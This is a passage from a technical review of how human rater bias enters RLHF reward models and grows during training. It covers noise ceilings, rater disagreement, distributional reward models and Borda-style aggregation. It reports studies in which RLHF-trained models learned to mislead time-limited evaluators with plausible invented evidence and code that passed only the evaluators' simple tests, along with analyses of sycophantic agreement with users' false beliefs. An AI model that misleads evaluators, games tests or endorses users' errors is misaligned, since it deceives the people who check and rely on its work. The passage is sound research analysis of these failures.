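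Dandekar and colleagues then ran an experiment with people. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched neither video. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 46 people per group and counted only choices made with extreme confidence. People who had watched the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had watched good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had watched no video.

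The experiment with people is evidence that raters' beliefs about a system affect their ratings, but it had no outside standard to check those ratings against, and nobody trained a car on the results. Only the simulation provides evidence that mistaken beliefs make a policy worse. The team recommends showing raters what the current system can do, a precaution that would take little effort.

### Strain at work

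Working conditions could push many raters in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful or distressing work change what raters reward. They suspect, for example, that strained raters may favor answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. They present no data to support this hypothesis.

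Their model gives each answer a score that depends on the rater's state. The share of raters who choose A is then the average, over all the states that raters are in, of

sigmoid(r(A, given the state) − r(B, given the state)).

Suppose 45% of rested raters and 65% of strained raters choose the more effusive of two answers. If one rater in ten is strained, the effusive answer wins 47% of comparisons. If half are strained, it wins 55%, and a faithful reward model will rank it first.

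This can happen even if each rater's strain is unrelated to anyone else's, so long as strain is common. If whole teams come under strain together, their labels also contain less information than their number suggests. By a standard statistical formula, n labels with a correlation of ρ between them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. A correlation of only 0.01 would reduce 1,000 labels to the equivalent of about 91. A developer who ignored the correlation would be far too confident in the result.

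Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, specify how large an effect would count, and propose a way to audit public models for the emotional style they describe. Testing some of the predictions requires records that only companies hold. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label or moderate harmful content, and much less is known about people who rank ordinary answers. Finding the predicted style in a finished model would also be weak evidence, because other parts of training could produce it. Following the same raters through easy and stressful periods, and giving them some of the same pairs in each, would be more convincing.

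### When approval rises and correctness does not

If raters miss certain errors, a policy trained to please them might learn to make those errors more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. (This is not the Wen group that tested the accuracy of reward models.) They used two tasks in which correctness could be checked without relying on those judgments. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established the right answers. In the other, a second model of the same size wrote short programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

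The team trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

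For the final comparison, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model they were judging, and both earned more for correct judgments. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming, simple-test rule |
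|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after training, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The bottom row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers.

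Random mistakes cannot account for these results. The readers were choosing between two possible answers, so guessing would have made them wrong half of the time, but with the task-specific reward model they were wrong 58.5% of the time. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two question-answering experiments and for 90% of the programmers. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

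The original model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

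### Were the raters to blame?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (first posted in December 2025) that faults in the training setup may have caused much of this. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment is informative about ordinary RLHF.

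Their main objection is that neither the reward models nor the policy saw the full passages. During training, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, because the code allowed it about 480 tokens and the passages averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and could increase its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

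They then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Next, they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

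When the critics removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly, but it was not enough by itself to reproduce the original decline. This counts against the critics' conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern. They did not retest the task-specific reward model or repeat the human evaluation.

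The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to represent realistic supervision, since people with little time cannot check a long text for every answer. They added that many developers have to shorten their training inputs, and that the judges whose ratings they used for the task-specific reward model could not see the whole passage either. The critics answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, including a tool that verified quotations. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the main text does not explain the omission.

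The disagreement determines which fault the experiment demonstrates. If the judges could recognize an invented quotation and the reward model could not, rewarding invented quotations was reward model error. If the judges also believed persuasive but false arguments, the reward model may have learned that weakness faithfully. Wen and colleagues did not ask the original judges to rate the trained policy's answers, so we don't know how much each fault contributed. The general reward model is even harder to classify because it was trained on people's comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, then used to score arguments about passages it was never given.

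The programming experiment is better evidence that a policy can learn to exploit rater bias. Its reward came from a rule that copied raters' reliance on simple tests, not from a learned reward model that could have misrepresented their judgments. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. For the full set of tests, the correlation with people was only 0.49. The critics point out that the experiment's code cut off about 35% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun the experiment without those limits.

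A control run by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the flawed rewards were at least partly responsible. They trained both models again, rewarding only answers and programs that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than before.

The objections to the training setup don't explain why the evaluators accepted so many wrong answers afterwards. The evaluators had the full passage, which the reward models lacked, but only three minutes to use it. If a developer had collected the next round of labels from them under the same conditions, even a reward model that fit those labels perfectly would have learned to reward many of the false arguments they accepted.

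## What disagreement between raters reveals

The evaluators in that experiment often made the same mistakes. On everyday prompts, however, two raters comparing the same pair of answers choose differently roughly 25% to 40% of the time. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes and others from real differences in taste, but both kinds limit the accuracy that any reward model can reach.

### The noise ceiling

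Suppose that on every pair of answers, 75% of raters would choose one answer and 25% the other. Two raters picked at random agree if both take the majority view or both take the minority view, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A reward model does best by always predicting the majority view, which matches a single rater's label 75% of the time. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. A model with 72% accuracy is therefore close to the maximum, even though it disagrees with 28% of the labels.

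Run backwards, the same reasoning turns an agreement rate into a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

The formula assumes that raters judge independently, that the test labels come from the same pool of raters, and that every pair splits the raters in the same proportion. The last assumption is rarely true. Suppose raters agree completely on a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two raters then agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5), and the ceiling is also 62.5%, because a model can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. An accuracy of 72% is impossible here, though it would be excellent if every pair split the raters in the same proportion and the agreement rate were unchanged. In general, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the figure from the formula.

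The ceiling is higher when each test label is a majority vote of several raters. In the first example, a vote of five raters matches the majority view 90% of the time, so a model could reach 90%. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for each pair. It puts one ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of the five who sided with the majority, and treats any accuracy above 78% as a sign of leaked test labels or faulty ground truth. But each rater's own vote helps decide the majority, which inflates this figure. Even if all five chose at random, the average share would be 69%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, computing the ceiling from one and testing the model on the other. A score clearly above the ceiling is then a reason to check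 for errors in the estimate or the test rather than to claim that the model outperforms people.

### Agreement and accuracy on a real dataset

HH-RLHF is a public set of preference labels that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the better one (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels that correctly predicted 72.6% of the held-out labels.

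For comparison, Bai and colleagues checked their own choices against the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three new crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 helpfulness pairs. They reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 among these raters, which corresponds to the same choice about 63% of the time.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
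|---|---|---|
| Researchers with original crowdworkers | 63% | 63–75% |
| New crowdworkers with one another | about 63% | 63–75% |
| New crowdworkers with original labels | 59% | 59–71% |

The reward model's 72.6% is near the top of the first two ranges and slightly above the third. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it also has plausible explanations. The original crowdworkers were judging replies to their own questions and knew what they wanted, so a stranger's agreement with them may understate how predictable their choices were. Early in the project, about 20 people also supplied about 80% of the data, and a reward model can learn the habits of such a small group. Even so, disagreement probably explains most of the 27-point gap between the reward model's accuracy and 100%.

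The same accuracy would be less impressive where raters agree more often. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The accuracy ceiling is therefore at most 84% for the first group and 87% for the second.

Agreement also depends on how the task is worded. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged each separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was evidently about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

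### Tastes, ambiguities and mistakes

Public datasets often contain only the majority's choice, which hides the individual votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released those votes for two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has three to five raters for each of about 12,000 pairs, and they scored every answer from 1 to 5. The team counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This definition covered 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

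The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into four classes. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
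| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. No fact check can show which length is right, so whether raters are biased on this pair depends on the chosen standard. Only the last class consists of faults that a fact check or a test could confirm.

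Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. The table supports this, but the researchers judged the causes themselves from small samples, and they agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The overall rate of divergence proves little by itself, because four raters who held the same view but each mislabeled 12% of pairs by mistake would fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as mistakes.

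Raters sometimes disagree only because they have to pick a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, a majority approved at least two answers. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce two or more majority-approved answers on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that several answers can be valid.

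### Labels without a preference behind them

Asking the same rater the same question twice separates taste from noise more directly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels would change if the question were repeated, because the rater had no settled preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later.

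Rater responses can be divided into four types. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no opinion but answers anyway. A constructed preference is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a flawed task or a rater misunderstanding it. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes and tends to stay stable.

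Four consistency checks can help to tell them apart:

- **Over time:** does the rater give the same item a similar score later?
- **Wording:** do equivalent phrasings get similar scores?
- **Order:** does the choice survive a change in the order of the options?
- **Across items:** do answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers out of 100, the same rater's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where raters score how harmful a prompt is, this happened in 240 of 673 cases (36%). The median rater's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

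The PluriHarms figure overstates rater inconsistency. It comes from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful, so careful raters should have scored the two differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave 0 to a reworded version.

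PRISM contained 44 cases in which a rater scored the same exchange inconsistently. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, then 50, then 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers used "non-attitude" only when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from the definition.

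In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistent raters' errors did not simply cancel out. This helps explain why removing inconsistent raters reversed the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues read the lower scores as a bias towards permissiveness. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters also leaves smaller panels, whose majorities change more easily by chance. Without an outside standard, nobody can say which group judged harm correctly.

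Inattention does not seem to fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of them, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The results may not fully apply to ordinary preference labels, because both datasets record scores, and a person whose scores drift from day to day may still compare two answers reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier, and leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

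### How raters read

When De Langis and colleagues collected the new HH-RLHF labels, they also recorded how their 300 participants read the answers. They blurred the text and had participants reveal it with the mouse, a method that earlier studies had found comparable to eye tracking.

Participants reread text in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose more often (38%) than the one they rejected (25%), as if to confirm their choice. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, and skipped more of the rejected answer (22 words on average, versus 16 for the chosen one).

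Raters who agreed with one another were more likely to reread. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, and they read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Both groups read almost exactly the same share of the text. This pattern fits hesitation over close calls better than haste, though the study shows only a correlation, and reading through a moving window may change how people read.

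Raters can agree because they share a bias. For example, if most raters stop reading before the last paragraph, those raters will miss any error in it, and their labels will match.

### Decisive scores on divided questions

A reward model can reach the noise ceiling and still misrepresent its raters, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair and the model gives the favored answer a 95% chance of being preferred, its accuracy on that pair is still as high as possible.

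Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of overconfidence in reward models they trained from Llama 3 8B. One learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, combined across raters. Its scores for the two answers were 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, or 1.34 when both sides of the disagreement had strong preferences. The average gap was 0.86 when most raters called a tie.

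A language model acting as a judge did no better, picking a winner on 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%.

This decisiveness is a reward model error even when no rater is wrong. If raters split evenly over the two necklace answers and the reward model gives the longer one a 79% chance of being preferred, the model has added 1.32 points of reward for length. A policy trained on that reward will learn to write longer answers, which suit only half of its users.

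Majority labels are partly responsible for the models' overconfidence. When three of four raters choose A, the majority label records only that A won, so a model that fits such labels perfectly becomes certain of A even though only 75% of raters chose it. Training on every individual label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, they gave the favored answer a 67% chance instead of 79%. However, they became hardly any better at distinguishing these pairs from ones where raters diverged.

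Bai and colleagues had found that their reward model for helpfulness was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% chance of winning did win about 75% of the time. Both findings can be true. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half. A model that gives the preferred answer a 75% chance on every pair is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is off by 20 percentage points on each pair.

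### Scores with a spread

A single score per answer cannot distinguish a pair on which raters have no preference from one that divides them sharply, since both should get a score difference of zero. Distributional reward models address this by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In Zhang and colleagues' main version, the scores that different raters would give answer A follow a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and standard deviation σ(A). The difference between A's score and B's determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 either way is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one.

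Suppose two answers have equal means and their scores vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie. If both are 2, it predicts only 14% ties, and 60% of raters will strongly prefer one answer or the other. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the raters' labels as closely as possible. To flag divided pairs, the team used

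|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)),

where a low value suggests division and λ is a weight chosen on separate data.

The measure of success was AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Standard Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The distributional model reached 0.615 on MultiPref and was just as accurate at predicting choices (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, though its accuracy was about two points lower. These are clear gains, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 still misranks nearly four in ten comparisons between a diverging pair and an agreed one.

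*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that wins and losses alone cannot determine the size of the spread in models of this kind, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds two coarse quality labels per answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing one at 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. The method improved results on four datasets with diverging preferences. But the quality labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so any errors in those sources could enter the new model.

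A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it poorly represents ratings of an answer that people either love or hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a separate probability to each rating, which allows several peaks. This method improved accuracy on standard benchmarks by 2.9 to 7.4%, but benchmark accuracy does not measure whether the peaks match real divisions among raters.

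### One score for a mixed crowd

Most reward models still give each answer one score, so that score has to combine the preferences of raters who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how it combines them. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

Their opening example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that including it lowers the benefit of an answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits the labels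 exactly scores that answer 1.39 points higher. Every rater reported their own interests correctly, but the labels as a group are biased if the outside standard is average benefit.

With three or more answers, how two of them rank against each other can depend on the other answers in the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels and every pair of answers compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the others.

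Suppose A is a detailed explanation of mortgages, B is a brief one, and C is a clumsier version of B. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Value to group 1 (60% of raters) | Value to group 2 (40%) | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% |
| B, brief | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| C, brief but clumsy | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The reward model still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C and those unanimous wins raise B's count of wins. Without C, A would have ranked first.

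The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 points above A, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. By the definitions used earlier, this is a reward model error of 0.71 on that pair. More labels cannot remove it, because three scores cannot reproduce all three splits. Group 1 could make its preferred option, A, win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose an option that beats every other option among the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

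The labels do not contain enough information to rank answers by average value instead. If group 2 valued A at −20, A's average would fall to −2 and B would have the higher average, but every rater would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value when differences between raters behave like the same kind of random noise for every answer.

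"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" examines rater disagreement in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model could not see which instruction a rater had followed. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 3.7% of the time. One trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, cut this to 13.4% when the researchers trained it on the same mixture and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This ranking penalizes answers that raters disagree about. Ranking by the middle of the range gave 32.1%, so the improvement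 came from penalizing disagreement and not from predicting a distribution alone.

### When raters agree and are wrong

Disagreement cannot expose a mistake that nearly all raters share. Suppose 95% of raters prefer answers with impressive-looking links. Two raters will then agree 90.5% of the time, the noise ceiling will be 95%, and a rater who always favors links will pass every consistency check. These results will be the same whether or not the links work. Bai and colleagues had not expected their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

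Consistency checks also miss a rater who always applies the same wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which different people take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. If all the raters took it to mean emotionally supportive, their labels would be stable and would agree closely, but somebody would still have to check whether the advice in the responses was good.

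## How rater bias passes into the reward and grows in training

A reward model easily learns a preference that nearly all raters share, because the labels repeat it consistently. Training can then turn a mild preference into the policy's usual behavior. Shapira and colleagues explain how in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled, but most of the mathematics applies to any feature that an answer can have or lack.

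### From the raters to the reward

Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The starting policy sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show directly how raters weigh the two, and Shapira and colleagues summarize those comparisons in one number:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. The average covers every such pair, weighting each answer by how often the starting policy would write it. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every pair, B is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405.

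The matching figure for the reward model is the reward gap, its average score for agreeing answers minus its average score for correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is positive exactly when B is positive. Their proof assumes that the reward model has unlimited labels and flexibility, and that some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

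Under these conditions, the best-fitting reward model matches the raters' preference share on every pair. Each score difference then equals the raters' log-odds, so the average difference equals B. A steady 60% preference for agreement becomes a bonus of 0.405 points.

B measures how far the raters are from an even split, whereas rater bias is their distance from the outside standard. If the outside standard puts the log-odds of the agreeing answer at −2 and the raters put them at −0.5, the reward still favors correction, but the raters lean towards agreement by 1.5 more than they should. A positive B can also be harmless if the feature makes answers better. *BA-DPO* proves that the labels cannot show whether a feature deserves its reward or every rater has the same bias towards it, since both explanations fit the labels equally well.

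Because B averages log-odds and not wins, a feature can win most comparisons and still lose reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses the user's mistake in an obviously dangerous way and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but

B = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09.

Agreeing answers win often but narrowly, and their rare losses are heavy enough that they score slightly below corrections on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate below 100%.

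They suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement with a false belief. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did. This is a conjecture they did not test.

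### When the reward model fits imperfectly

Real reward models do not match their raters on every pair. Let e be the average distance between the reward model's probability and the raters' share, ignoring its direction. Let d be a margin such that all these probabilities lie between d and 1 − d. Shapira and colleagues prove that

reward gap ≥ B − e / (d(1 − d)).

B is the raters' contribution, and the second term is the most that reward model error can subtract from it. Dividing by d(1 − d) converts an error in probability into an error in log-odds. This is needed because a one-percentage-point change in probability shifts the log-odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

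If the raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and d is 0.2, then d(1 − d) is 0.16, and the gap must be positive if e is below 0.405 × 0.16, or about 0.065. In this case, an average error of less than 6.5 percentage points cannot remove the bonus for agreement.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the reward model gave every agreeing answer a 70% chance, e would be 0.10 and the actual gap would be 0.85, but the inequality would guarantee only a gap above −0.22. The inequality is this loose because it covers the worst case, in which every error works against the feature. Using it also requires raters' votes on the pairs in question, since both B and e depend on them.

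Some errors remain even with unlimited labels, as in the example of the three mortgage explanations. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections. One agreeing answer beats the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction beats the second 94% of the time, and the second beats that same agreeing answer 64% of the time. No set of scores can match these circular preferences. Raters favor agreement overall (B is 0.32), but reward model error reverses that preference, and the best-fitting scores put agreeing answers an average of 0.07 points below corrections.

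### How a faithfully learned bias grows

Now suppose the reward model has no error at all. In theory, training with a KL penalty ends with a policy that reweights the starting policy's answers:

new probability = starting probability × e^(t × reward) / Z.

The tilt strength t equals 1/β, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues instead use β for the tilt strength. Z is the average of e^(t × reward) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

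If answers that agree with the user score 0.405 points higher than corrections and nothing else affects the score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of tilt strength. The table starts from a policy that agrees 20% of the time.

| Tilt strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that agree | 20.0% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 65.5% | 93.5% |

The raters' preference is 60% in every column, and the reward model reproduces it exactly, so the bias in the reward stays at 0.405. Only its effect on the policy's answers grows. A policy that began evenly split would match the raters' 60% at a tilt strength of 1, the special case that Xiao and colleagues identify as undistorted, and would exceed 60% at any higher strength.

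The tilt strength means little without the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A developer who doubles all the scores and leaves β unchanged therefore doubles the pressure toward high-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues also give a formula for any pattern of rewards:

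change in share = covariance(feature, e^(t × reward)) / Z.

The feature counts as 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest, and the covariance runs over the starting policy's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to receive larger weights, where an answer's weight is e^(t × reward). If p is the starting share, the covariance equals

p(1 − p) × (average weight with the feature − average weight without it).

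At a tilt strength of 5, agreeing answers in the example have a weight of 7.59 and corrections have a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59, or 1.055, and Z is 2.319. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of 45.5 percentage points in the share of agreeing answers, from 20% to 65.5%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting policy rarely shows the feature. If only one answer in 1,000 agreed with the user, a tilt strength of 5 would raise the share to 0.8%, but a tilt strength of 20 would raise it to 77%. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a starting policy confident of its facts effectively prevents the growth therefore holds under moderate pressure but not under strong pressure.

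Under weak pressure, the change is approximately t × covariance(feature, reward), so its direction depends only on average rewards, and therefore on the sign of B. Stronger pressure gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers, so in practice a negative B is poor protection against growth in the feature. In the earlier example, raters punished one agreeing answer in ten so heavily that B was −0.09. Training on their preferences reduces agreement only while the tilt strength is below about 0.1. At a strength of 5, agreement rises from 20% to 63%, because the policy drops the dangerous endorsements and writes more of the ordinary ones.

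Stronger optimization pressure can also reduce agreement. In another of the team's constructions, agreeing answers always score 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score far above 1. Weak pressure increases agreement, but strong pressure favors the few high-scoring corrections, so agreement falls.

Choosing the best of N samples follows a similar rule, which is exact:

change in share = N × covariance(feature, U^(N − 1)).

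U is an answer's rank, the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. Because only ranks count, the effect of a bonus for agreeing depends on how much other qualities affect the scores. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, even slightly, the best of 16 samples would agree with the user 97% of the time. If other qualities gave the scores a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a bonus of 0.405 would raise agreement only to about 33%.

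An experiment in *BA-DPO* shows this growth from a bias of known size. Every answer ended with a signature, and 60 simulated raters favored first names associated with women by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. A rater with that bias would choose the answer with such a name 73% of the time if the answers were otherwise equal. The experiment trained two policies, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Training raised the policies' use of the favored names from about half the time to 96–97% of the time.

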